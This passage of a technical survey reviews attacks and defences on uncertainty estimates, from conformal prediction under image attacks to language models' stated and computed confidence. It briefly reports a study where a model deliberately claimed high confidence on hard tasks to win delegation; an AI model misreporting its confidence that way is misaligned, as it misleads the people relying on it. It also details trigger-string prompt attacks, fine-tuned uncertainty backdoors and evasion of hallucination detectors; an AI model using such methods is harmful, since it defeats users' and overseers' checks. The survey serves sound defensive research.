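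Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration images as well as the test images. If the two attacks match, both sets of images come from the same distribution and the usual guarantee holds again. The operator rarely knows how strong the later attack will be, so Qian and Xing study what happens when the strengths differ.

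A stronger calibration attack raises coverage but makes the sets larger. For a target of 90%, coverage stays between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths. According to the theory, a stronger calibration attack moves this range upwards without changing its width. In experiments with calibration attacks of 8/255 and 16/255, the range also became wider, which the theory doesn't explain.

All the attacks in these experiments took a single gradient step, so the result doesn't bound worst-case coverage. An attacker who takes 100 steps within the same budget would probably lower the correct label's score further than the calibration attack did, and coverage could then drop below the range.

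Qian and Xing left the 2021 smoothing method out of their comparison because it lost coverage in a preliminary test on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. This doesn't disprove the method's guarantee, which limits the L2 length of the change, because 8/255 per pixel allows an L2 length about seven times the 0.25 used in the examples above.

### Poisoned data

An attacker who can tamper with the training or calibration data doesn't need to alter the test image. Qian and Xing describe a 2025 method by Scholten and Günnemann that splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. An altered record then affects only the model trained on it, which limits how far the attacker can shift the combined result. The method has proven guarantees against poisoned training data and attacks at test time.

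Calibration data can be protected in a similar way. Suppose an attacker replaces five of the 99 calibration scores in the earlier example. The threshold, which is the tenth-lowest score, can then be no higher than the original fifteenth-lowest, so coverage falls to 85% at worst. An operator who expects up to five altered scores can use the fifth-lowest as the threshold instead and keep 90% coverage. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the designers of CAS also derived bounds for poisoning.

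### What an adaptive attacker can still do

Within the L2 budget, an attacker who knows the weights, the threshold and σ can't push a smoothed confidence outside its limits or a robust set's coverage below its target. Using more steps, a better loss or a substitute model doesn't help. The attacker can still exceed the budget, change the input in another way, choose the inputs, or attack something other than coverage.

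Larger budgets quickly make the guarantees useless. At 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, r can reach 1.74. With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.60 could fall to 0.0006, so a robust set would have to include nearly every label. Stronger noise would slow the decline, but σ = 0.5 is already half the brightness range, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that more noise makes the sets larger at small budgets.

Other kinds of change need their own certificates. A slight rotation or shift can easily change an image by more than 0.25 in L2 distance while leaving it recognisable. BinCP also works with other types of noise, for instance to cover features being added to or removed from graph data, but the operator has to choose the type of change in advance.

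A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over randomly drawn inputs, so it doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. About one clean image in ten may already get a prediction set that omits the correct label, and an attacker who finds such images can submit them repeatedly without altering them.

An attacker can also leave coverage alone and make the sets too large to use, which is an underconfidence attack. Bao and colleagues designed one called OPSA. It looks for a change that maximises

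Σ sigmoid((fₖ − f_y)/T),

where fₖ is the logit of class k, f_y is that of the correct class, and the sum covers all classes. With a small T, this roughly counts the labels that score above the correct one. Any set that contains the correct label must contain those labels too, so the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold. For logits of (3, 1, 0), with the first class correct and T = 1, the sum is 0.67. If the attack changes them to (1.5, 1.3, 0), it rises to 1.13.

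The table shows average set sizes for adversarially trained networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a coverage target of 90%. Both attacks used ten steps. Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images in the same way as the test images, so coverage stayed close to 90% but the sets grew larger.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, OPSA | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, OPSA |
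|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 | 8.8 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 | 8.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| Training on OPSA | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 33.9 | 32.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the OPSA attack made prediction sets about four times as large for the three methods whose sets were smallest beforehand. Training on OPSA gave the smallest sets on CIFAR-10 but helped little on CIFAR-100. OPSA was only slightly stronger than PGD, and it was weaker than PGD against networks trained on OPSA, so a tester should run both attacks.

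None of these networks had a certificate. Smoothing would also limit this attack, because it bounds how far an attacker can raise a label's share. With σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and a robust threshold of 0.40, the attacker can add only labels that started with a share of at least 0.23. In the earlier example with five labels, the attacker could add the label with a share of 0.30 but not the one with 0.10, so the set could grow from three labels to four.

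## The confidence that language models state in words

Most of the defences so far start from a score computed from the network, such as a softmax probability. Users of commercial language models often can't get such a score, because many services, including Anthropic's Claude API, return only text (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*). The obvious substitute is to ask the model how sure it is. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, used only stated confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

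Researchers call such a number verbal confidence. The model generates "80%" the same way it generates any other text, so anything in the prompt can influence the number. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, by Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu, is the main study of how attackers can exploit this. Obadinma also worked on the calibration attacks described earlier.

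### Four ways of asking

Obadinma and Zhu compare four ways of getting a confidence score:

- Direct: the model gives an answer and a percentage, such as "A, 80%".
- With reasoning: the model thinks the question through first, then gives both.
- Step by step: the model gives a percentage for each step of its reasoning and another for the final answer. The score is the geometric mean of them all.
- Averaged: the model answers with reasoning three times, with some randomness. The score is the average of the three percentages, and the answer is the most common one.

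Step-by-step scores start lower than the others, and one low-confidence step can reduce them further. For example, step confidences of 90%, 70% and 85% have a geometric mean of 81%. If an attack halves the second to 35%, the mean falls to 64%, even though the model's confidence in its final answer is unchanged.

The questions came from three datasets: MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning). Most of the experiments used 200 questions per dataset and two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. A smaller set of experiments used Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now old.

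### Changed words and added words

Both kinds of attack are black-box and use the stated confidence as their only guide. The first kind changes the wording slightly, through synonyms, typos, swapped neighbours or deletions. In two of its four versions, the attacker first deletes each word in turn to measure its effect on the confidence, then starts with the words that have the largest effect. The attacker keeps a change if it lowers the confidence and an automatic similarity score indicates that the text still means roughly the same. The attack stops as soon as the answer changes.

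The second kind of attack adds a fixed string of trigger words to the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every user's question. A genetic algorithm finds the string, starting from 20 candidates of 20 words each. Each round keeps the four that lower average confidence most and fills the other places by splicing candidates together and replacing words at random. By the researchers' formula, 20 to 50 rounds take roughly 36,000 to 65,000 calls to the model, but the finished string then works on questions that were not used in the search. A variant evolves ordinary sentences instead, using GPT-4 to rewrite them.

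An attacker might lower a model's confidence to hide information from its user. Obadinma and Zhu imagine a lawyer who uses a language model to pick out relevant past cases and reads only those it rates with high confidence. Someone who can edit the case database could make the important cases score low, so that the lawyer would never read them.

### How far confidence fell

Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers changed stated confidence by at most five points. Attacks aimed at confidence had a larger effect. Across the two smaller models, the most effective method of changing words in the question lowered stated confidence on 42.5% of questions. The average drop was 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points over all questions.

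The trigger strings gave these results, averaged over the three datasets and four ways of asking. The control is a string of 20 random words related to confidence.

| | Random words | Evolved words | Evolved sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fall in confidence (points) | 0.3 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3.5, fall in confidence (points) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, right answers changed | 45.2% | 55.9% | 7.2% |
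| GPT-3.5, right answers changed | 5.9% | 6.9% | 6.5% |

The search clearly mattered for confidence. It mattered much less for the answers, since random words upset Llama-3-8B nearly as often as evolved ones.

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in average confidence of up to 30%, comes from the evolved words, which lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points on TruthfulQA when it answered with reasoning. This figure is somewhat suspect, because the published rates of changed answers are possible only if the model had 11 of the 200 questions right before the attack. In the experiment with evolved sentences, the same model must have given at least 75 right answers on the same dataset when asked in the same way. The difference probably comes from the set-up, perhaps from how the software read the answers, rather than from the model's knowledge.

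The software records a missing confidence score as a pure guess, which is 25% on a question with four options. A trigger that only garbled the format of a reply would therefore appear to have cut confidence by 60 points. Obadinma and Zhu describe missing scores as rare.

Their tables also include a fall larger than the 30% figure. Changing words in the system prompt, with the question untouched, took Llama-3-8B from 92.4 to 51.8 on StrategyQA with reasoning.

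The claim that attacks changed up to 100% of right answers needs the same care, because one of those cases apparently had only seven right answers to change. The averages are a better guide. On the smaller models, attacks that changed words in the question altered an average of 42% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones. On GPT-4o, two such attacks altered 13% and 25% of right answers.

The attack still lowered average confidence, by 9.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 on GPT-3.5, when the researchers made it reject every edit that changed the answer. This restricted version is the closest equivalent here to an underconfidence attack on an image classifier.

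Deleting most of a question's words changed the models' average stated confidence by less than 15 points, even though their answers changed more and more often as words were removed. This stability isn't useful robustness, because confidence should fall when most of the question is missing. The models also rarely reported less than 50% confidence, whatever the input, which gives a user little basis for choosing a threshold.

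Expected calibration error (ECE) is an unreliable measure of the damage these attacks do. On medical questions answered with reasoning, one attack raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.097 to 0.229. In several cases, however, the attacks lowered Llama-3-70B's ECE because the model was already overconfident.

### Averaging did not help

Of the methods here, averaging over samples is the most like an ensemble, so it might make the score more stable. The table gives the share of questions on which an attack lowered confidence, averaged over the three datasets. Only figures within the same row can be compared fairly, because those for the smaller models are for synonym changes and those for the larger models combine two attacks.

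| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Step by step | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.7% | 53.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 11.2% | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 17.3% | 15.3% | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 24.3% | 58.8% | 49.2% |

The attacks affected averaged confidence more often than direct confidence in all six comparisons on the smaller models and in nine of twelve on the larger ones.

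Some of this is noise, because the average of three random samples varies even when the question is unchanged, and the attacker tries many edits and keeps any that scores lower. If each edit has a 10% chance of lowering the score by luck, ten edits will produce at least one lower score 65% of the time. The control with random words also suggests noise, since it affected the averaged score on 73% to 91% of questions with Llama-3-8B but moved the mean by only about a point.

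The size of the fall is less sensitive to this problem, and by that measure direct and averaged answers differ little on the larger models. Llama-3-70B lost 2.1 points with direct answers and 2.4 with averaged ones, and GPT-4o lost 3.5 and 4.1. It is fair to conclude that averaging three samples gave no protection, but not that it made things much worse. The three samples come from the same model reading the same altered text, so they share weaknesses even more closely than separately trained networks do.

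### The defences

Obadinma and Zhu tested five defences. They borrowed four from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and devised the fifth themselves. Two of them alter the system prompt in the hope of breaking the trigger:

- Paraphrasing has GPT-3.5 rewrite the system prompt.
- SmoothLLM makes five copies of the system prompt, replaces 10% of the characters in each at random, and runs them all. It returns the most common answer and the average confidence. The idea resembles randomised smoothing, but this version has no certificate.

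They were tested against the triggers made of ordinary sentences. The table shows how far average confidence fell compared with the original prompt without a trigger, averaged over the three datasets and the three ways of asking that don't involve sampling. A negative number means confidence rose.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, no defence | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Trigger, paraphrased | 8.6 | 12.6 |
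| Trigger, SmoothLLM | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| No trigger, paraphrased | −0.1 | 10.1 |
| No trigger, SmoothLLM | 0.9 | 4.1 |

Paraphrasing made matters worse on both models. On GPT-3.5, paraphrasing a clean prompt lowered confidence more than the attack did. The two numbers for Llama-3-8B in the last rows are small because large shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Paraphrasing clean prompts raised its average confidence by as much as 24.8 points in some cases and lowered it by as much as 7.9 in others. The worst case was Llama-3-8B answering medical questions directly, where the trigger alone lowered confidence by 0.9 points and the trigger plus paraphrasing lowered it by 34.5.

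Obadinma and Zhu call defences that rewrite or scramble the system prompt counterproductive because the prompt contains the instructions for reporting confidence, so changing it probably disturbs the score the defence should protect. A jailbreak defence can damage the prompt somewhat as long as the model still refuses, whereas a defence for confidence scores has to leave the score unchanged.

The other three defences are filters, which reject suspicious prompts but don't alter them. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is to a language model by averaging −log p over its tokens (words and word fragments), where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The second filter is a trained gibberish detector from LLM-Guard, a software toolkit. For the third, which they devised themselves, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a prompt contained nonsense or an attempt to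 lower confidence.

The perplexity filter worked well against evolved words, catching 86% to 100% of the prompts on which they had lowered confidence, at a threshold that let every clean prompt through. It missed most evolved sentences in eight of nine settings, where it caught 0% to 49%, and caught 74.5% in the other. LLM-Guard caught none of the evolved sentences in five of the nine settings and all of them in one. GPT-4 never caught more than about 24%, and it wrongly flagged up to 19% of clean prompts. The sentences were hard for it to detect because GPT-4 had also helped to write them, and they read like ordinary advice to be cautious.

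Obadinma and Zhu did not try the perplexity filter with GPT-3.5, because that model does not provide its token probabilities. An operator could instead measure perplexity with a separate open model.

The attackers had not adapted to any of these defences. They optimised the triggers against undefended models, and accounted for the filters only by choosing natural sentences over strings of words. Four of the five defences therefore failed a test that was easier than the adaptive attacks they need to withstand. The exception, the perplexity filter, worked against evolved words, but an attacker who knows about the filter can switch to sentences. Against SmoothLLM, an adaptive attacker would evolve the trigger on scrambled copies of the prompt, much as attackers average gradients over a defence's random choices.

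### Raising confidence

All these attacks lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu left out attacks that raise it because the models already report such high confidence that there is little room to increase it. That is true on average, but an overconfidence attack only has to lift a few doubtful answers over the threshold.

Their appendix shows that this can be easy. They added short remarks or instructions about confidence to the user's question, without optimising the wording. One that expressed complete certainty raised GPT-3.5's average step-by-step confidence by 28 points, to 97%. The same kind of text worked less well in the system prompt, particularly on GPT-3.5. Requests for low confidence had a larger effect, lowering the same model's confidence in its direct answers by over 60 points. An attacker who can write into the prompt may not need a genetic algorithm, although plain requests are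 the easiest kind of manipulation for a human reader to spot.

The image attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* raises confidence in wrong answers, but the paper's main results do not include stated confidence.

A model may also inflate its confidence without any attacker. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model with the goal of getting people to delegate tasks to it learned its true chance of success on each task, then chose what to report. It signalled high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance of success was low. Filtering inputs would not help, because the input has not been manipulated.

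Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components in the middle and later layers, and improved calibration by intervening on them while the model ran. This is a possible remedy for ordinary overconfidence, but the result doesn't establish whether it would withstand an attack. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which people who rely on stated confidence usually lack.

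### Stated confidence as a guide for attackers

Stated confidence can also help an attacker who only wants to change the model's answer. Without access to the model's probabilities, an attacker who alters a word learns nothing until the answer changes. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, got feedback sooner by asking the model to state its confidence after every change.

They ask the model for 20 guesses at once on some tasks and 6 on others, and then ask it to rate each guess on a five-level scale from "Lowest" (1 point) to "Highest" (5 points). Adding up the points for each possible answer gives a rough probability. If five guesses of "true" get 4 points each and one guess of "false" gets 2, "true" has 20 of the 22 points, or 0.91, before a small correction. The attacker replaces up to five words with synonyms, one at a time, and keeps each replacement that lowers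 this probability.

The table compares the method with SSPAttack, an earlier attack that sees only the answers. Success means changing an answer that was right.

| Model and task | SSPAttack | With stated confidence | Queries per success, SSPAttack | Queries per success, with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 9.7% | 19.7% | 83 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 26.7% | 30.7% | 153 | 42 |
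| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 29.7% | 45.7% | 20 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, film reviews | 5.3% | 14.6% | 61 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, news topics | 1.1% | 9.2% | 144 | 82 |
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 20.0% | 29.7% | 19 | 21 |

GPT-4o resisted better than the small model, but the guidance raised the success rate in every row. A single numerical confidence score worked less well than the points system, probably because it gives a coarser signal. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to compare two inputs guides an attacker better than asking it for percentages, and that more capable models are generally easier to exploit this way.

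The better a model's stated confidence tracks its real chance of being right, the more useful it is to an attacker. Formento and colleagues reject adding noise or deliberately worsening the calibration, because honest users need the number too. They suggest training on the attacked texts, or watching for users who send many near-identical questions while the confidence gradually falls, but they tested neither. Watching for such users seems more promising against the attacks that Obadinma and Zhu ran on single questions than against a trigger string, which an attacker can evolve on their own account and then use elsewhere.

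### Newer models

Tests on more recent models mostly use rewording, contradiction and persuasion rather than attacks optimised to change the stated confidence. Harmless rewording has little effect on that confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average robustness scores of 0.99 across rewordings of the request for an answer and 0.91 across rewordings of the request for confidence. Models of up to 32 billion parameters were less robust.

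Pressure in conversation has a larger effect. *Certainty robustness* (2026) challenged models' answers in follow-up messages and found that good calibration did not guarantee stable answers. Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often changed its answers when the user flatly contradicted it, and GPT-5.2 was very sensitive to even a hint of doubt.

Calibration seems to be improving, at least when models judge whether texts are faithful to their sources. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the confidence stated by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on this task matched the accuracy of their verdicts more closely than that of their predecessors did. By Formento and colleagues' reasoning, better calibration could make these models more useful to attackers as well as to users.

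Asking a model to state its confidence may even make it easier to talk out of its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tried to persuade models to change their answers, and in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset they gave way more easily when they also had to state their confidence. When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually been falling for several turns. An operator who logs confidence at every turn might use such a decline as a warning, provided the persuader isn't also manipulating the stated confidence.

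## Uncertainty computed from a language model's outputs

An operator who can see a model's token probabilities, or ask it the same question several times, can compute an uncertainty score instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. Attackers can still distort these scores through the prompt or by tampering with the model. Scores based on agreement between repeated answers have resisted hostile prompts best, but the prompts tried so far were fairly weak attacks.

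### From token probabilities to meanings

The simplest score is the average log probability that a language model gives to the tokens in its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is −0.34, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.71.

This score mixes doubt about wording with doubt about content. A model may hesitate between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without any doubt about the city. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes most of that effect:

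1. Ask the question several times, with some randomness in the generation.
2. Put two answers in the same group if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose ten answers, grouped by meaning, fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy of the exact wordings would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even though seven of them mean the same thing. This version of semantic entropy only counts answers, so it works with services that return just text. Other versions weight each answer by its probability.

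Agreement scores compare the answers pair by pair. In the simplest case, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, one such score is 1 − (7² + 2² + 1²)/10² = 0.46, the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement differ in meaning.

Small samples make a model look too certain because they often miss less likely meanings. A meaning with a true share of 10% fails to appear in five samples 59% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the count-based version of semantic entropy underestimates the true value, and corrects it by estimating how many meanings the model could produce.

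### Agreement on a wrong answer

Repeated answers can also agree on a mistake, because models pick up popular misconceptions in training and repeat them consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) computed semantic entropy from five samples per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.58. Classifiers that used the model's internal state had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

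Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, try to catch some of these cases. In their toy example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. The uncertainty u, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.55, just under the rejection threshold of 0.58. Their method then raises u when the largest group looks fragile, for instance because its members differ a lot in meaning:

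û = λu / (1 + (λ − 1)u), with λ ≥ 1.

A λ of about 1.33 raises an uncertainty of 0.55 to 0.62, and the system abstains. But if u is 0, û is 0 for any λ, so an attacker who gets all ten samples to say "Sydney" defeats the adjustment completely. The method also sets its threshold by ordinary conformal calibration, whose guarantee doesn't cover hostile prompts.

### Prompts written to upset the scores

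*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) compared 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. Seven methods use token probabilities, including weighted semantic entropy. Another seven compare sampled answers, three use the model's internal state, and two ask the model to judge its own answer.

Thresholds proved unreliable even without an attacker. The researchers set each method's thresholds to catch given shares of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual shares were from those targets. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy with Llama-3-8B missed by 3.5 percentage points on average when they chose the thresholds on other trivia questions, and by 7.3 points when they chose them on school mathematics problems. The same switch raised the error from 3.5 points to 25.5 for P(True), which uses the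 probability the model gives to its answer being true.

Bakman and colleagues placed an adversarial instruction before each question. For Llama-3-8B, they used a fixed, hand-written instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, a language model rewrote that instruction over 15 rounds. In each round, it received the earlier attempts, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 150 trivia questions, and the performance of three uncertainty methods. It was told to make the methods fail without changing accuracy, but the researchers chose the final prompt by how much it worsened the methods' performance. That prompt told GPT-4o-mini to present every answer as indisputably correct, whether or not it was.

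Typos and earlier chat messages had little effect on most methods, but the hostile instructions made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Methods based on token probabilities declined most on GPT-4o-mini, and those based on agreement declined least. Bakman and colleagues plot these declines but don't list the values.

A plausible reason for the difference is that an instruction to sound certain can make each token more probable without changing which answers the model gives. A model that would say "Sydney" six times in ten and "Canberra" four times may still give those answers in the same proportions, but more emphatically. Poor transfer alone doesn't explain the result, because two of the three methods used to guide the search measured agreement.

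Still, 15 rounds is a short search, and telling a model to sound confident only indirectly attacks the agreement between its samples. A more direct prompt would supply a false fact that pushes every sample towards the same wrong answer, much as the stabilising attack pushed every member of an image ensemble towards one class.

False information doesn't always make a model's answers agree. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studied attackers who intercept and alter a user's query to make the model answer wrongly. Classifiers trained on the uncertainty of the answers detected three kinds of altered query with average AUROCs of 0.95, 0.87 and 0.89. A single classifier for all three did worse, because each kind affected uncertainty differently. An attacker who also controlled the uncertainty would presumably be harder to detect.

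### Combining the scores

Bakman and colleagues also combined the methods, using 100 labelled examples to put their scores on a common scale. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it works perfectly. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
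|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of standardised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on recalibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Combining the scores helped, but by at most 0.06, and a plain average did worse than the best single score on the mathematics problems. These figures are for ordinary questions, so they don't show whether a combination resists hostile prompts better. One instruction can shift the seven probability-based scores together, which would partly distort an average that includes them. A linear model fitted on ordinary questions could do even worse if it gave those scores most of the weight.

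### Making doubt expensive

Some companies save money with a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to an expensive one only when its confidence is below a threshold. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes an underconfidence attack on cascades that answer questions about images. The attacker lowers the cheap model's computed confidence, so the system calls the expensive model more often than the operator planned.

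Suppose a cascade first answers every question with a cheap model, at 1 unit per question, and the operator expects to pass 20% of questions on to an expensive model, at 20 units each. The average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units per question. An attacker who gets every question passed on raises it to 21. The answers may even improve, so checking accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) attacks cascades of text models with optimised prompts.

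*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) shows roughly how far an image can raise a model's entropy, although the attack aims to disrupt the output, not preserve it. With full access to the models and no limit on changes to the image, the best attack multiplied entropy by 5.1 on average. Altering only a patch covering about 9% of the image multiplied it by 3.1. Changes too small to see also raised entropy reliably, but less. On models the attacker couldn't access, the factor was 1.65 with unlimited changes and about 1.1 with smaller ones. A cascade whose first model is publicly available is therefore much more exposed than one whose models are all private.

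### A trigger planted by fine-tuning

Some attackers can change the model as well as its input. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Their trigger makes the model uncertain about multiple-choice questions without changing its answers.

They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 questions, half of them containing the trigger, to minimise

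λ · KL(U ‖ P) + L.

P is the model's probability distribution over the options when the trigger is present, U is the uniform distribution over them, and KL measures how far P is from U. L is the usual classification loss, with the model's original answers as the labels. The first term flattens the probabilities, and the second keeps the original answer the most probable. With six options, for example, the probability of the model's answer might fall from 0.95 to 0.20 while that of each other option rises from 0.01 to 0.16. The answer stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.28 to 1.79 nats, almost the maximum.

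A short inserted string worked as a trigger on 100% of test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Two subtler triggers, changing "Answer:" to "The answer is" and rewriting the prompt in Shakespearean style, also worked on 100% of questions in most cases. Accuracy on questions without a trigger hardly changed.

Zeng and colleagues measure attack success in two ways, by whether entropy rises at all and by whether a conformal prediction set gains at least one option, and they report the lower of the two rates. A rate of 100% therefore means that every prediction set grew, but some answers could still be above a given confidence threshold.

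The backdoor mostly kept working when the prompt or the type of question changed. When the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, the success rate fell to 76.8% on Mistral-7B and stayed at 100% on the other three models. On medical exam questions, it was 57.2% on Mistral-7B and high on the other three.

The researchers tried three defences, all on Mistral-7B with the inserted string. Fine-tuning on another 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. ONION, which deletes words that make a text look unnatural to a small language model, left it at 98%. Removing the 20% of the model's parameters closest to zero worked best, but the attack still succeeded 76.8% of the time.

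Further fine-tuning probably failed because the clean questions never contained the trigger, so nothing in the training penalised the planted response. Filters like ONION are more fundamentally limited because they look for unusual inputs, and an attacker can choose an ordinary phrase as the trigger. No filter can block "The answer is" without blocking many honest users. A smoothing certificate would not remove the problem either, because it describes the model as it is, including the planted behaviour.

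Zeng and colleagues only raised uncertainty. The same method could presumably lower it by replacing U with a distribution that strongly favours the model's original answer, right or wrong.

*CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that needs no trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a small add-on to four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which lowered the entropy of the models' token probabilities and shifted other internal signals that detectors use to recognise made-up answers. They then fed the same answers through the original and altered models, so any difference came from the models' internals, not the text. Every detector tested performed worse on the altered models, including perplexity, token entropy and a classifier that predicts semantic entropy from a single pass.

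The detectors kept the settings chosen for the original models, so refitting them might recover some of the loss. Min and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside evidence or a second model, which an attacker who has altered only one model can't control.

### Tying entropy to sensitivity

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a model should be uncertain wherever a small rewording would change its prediction. For an input x, their score is

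S(x) − λH(x),

where S is the average difference between the model's predictions for x and for reworded copies, and H is the entropy of its prediction. In one of their examples, an ordinary model has a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02. With λ = 1 the score is 0.32, so the model is far more certain than it should be. After their training, the two values are 0.11 and 0.14 and the score is −0.03.

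The training adds two penalties to the usual loss. One applies when rewording changes the prediction, and the other when the score is above zero. These were the results for question answering:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy after rewording | ECE | AUROC for spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.2% | 61.8% | 0.142 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial training | 73.1% | 69.8% | 0.157 | 0.63 |
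| Temperature scaling | 74.2% | 61.8% | 0.071 | 0.63 |
| New training method | 74.8% | 73.1% | 0.058 | 0.74 |

The test changes came from the same mixture as the training changes: 50% paraphrases, 30% small edits such as synonyms, and 20% changes found by searching for words that move the prediction. That search is a kind of attack, but it isn't designed to defeat the score. The paper also doesn't name the model or the datasets, so the results are hard to check.

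Hiremath and Hiremath try to prove that the score limits the worst-case error, but their proof mistakenly replaces the largest change over all rewordings with the average change. If nine rewordings leave the prediction unchanged and a tenth changes it by 1, the average change is 0.1 but the largest is 1. The proof also reverses an inequality in another step.

The score is also easy to exploit when a system uses it to decide whether to abstain. The system abstains when the score is too high, but raising the entropy lowers the score. If an input has a sensitivity of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.1, an attacker who raises the entropy to 0.6 moves the score from 0.2 to −0.3, and the system answers even though the model is much less sure. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest adding a separate limit on entropy, which would prevent this. That limit wouldn't stop an attacker who makes the model confidently and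 stably wrong, because sensitivity and entropy are then both near zero and the score looks ideal.

### Entropy, uncertainty and geometry together

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, combined three defences for Llama-3-8B:

- The entropy defence rejects a prompt if the entropy of the first output token is above a threshold.
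- The uncertainty defence trains the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers, and measures confidence as the probability of "sure" divided by the combined probability of "sure" and "unsure".
- The geometric defence removes the strongest shared direction from the model's internal representation of the text, on the theory that attacks exploit it. It never refuses to answer.

A small network looks at 31 features of the input and the three defences' outputs, then selects one defence for each input. The attacks were standard recipes that introduce typos or swap in synonyms. The combination had the highest accuracy under attack on all four datasets, but Abouzaid and colleagues calculated accuracy only for the inputs that the system answered. The last column below multiplies that accuracy by the share of attacked inputs answered:

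| Dataset | Geometric defence alone, accuracy | Combination, accuracy when it answers | Combination, share refused | Combination, right answers among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 76.3% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 16.9% |
| HotpotQA | 76.3% | 79.9% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
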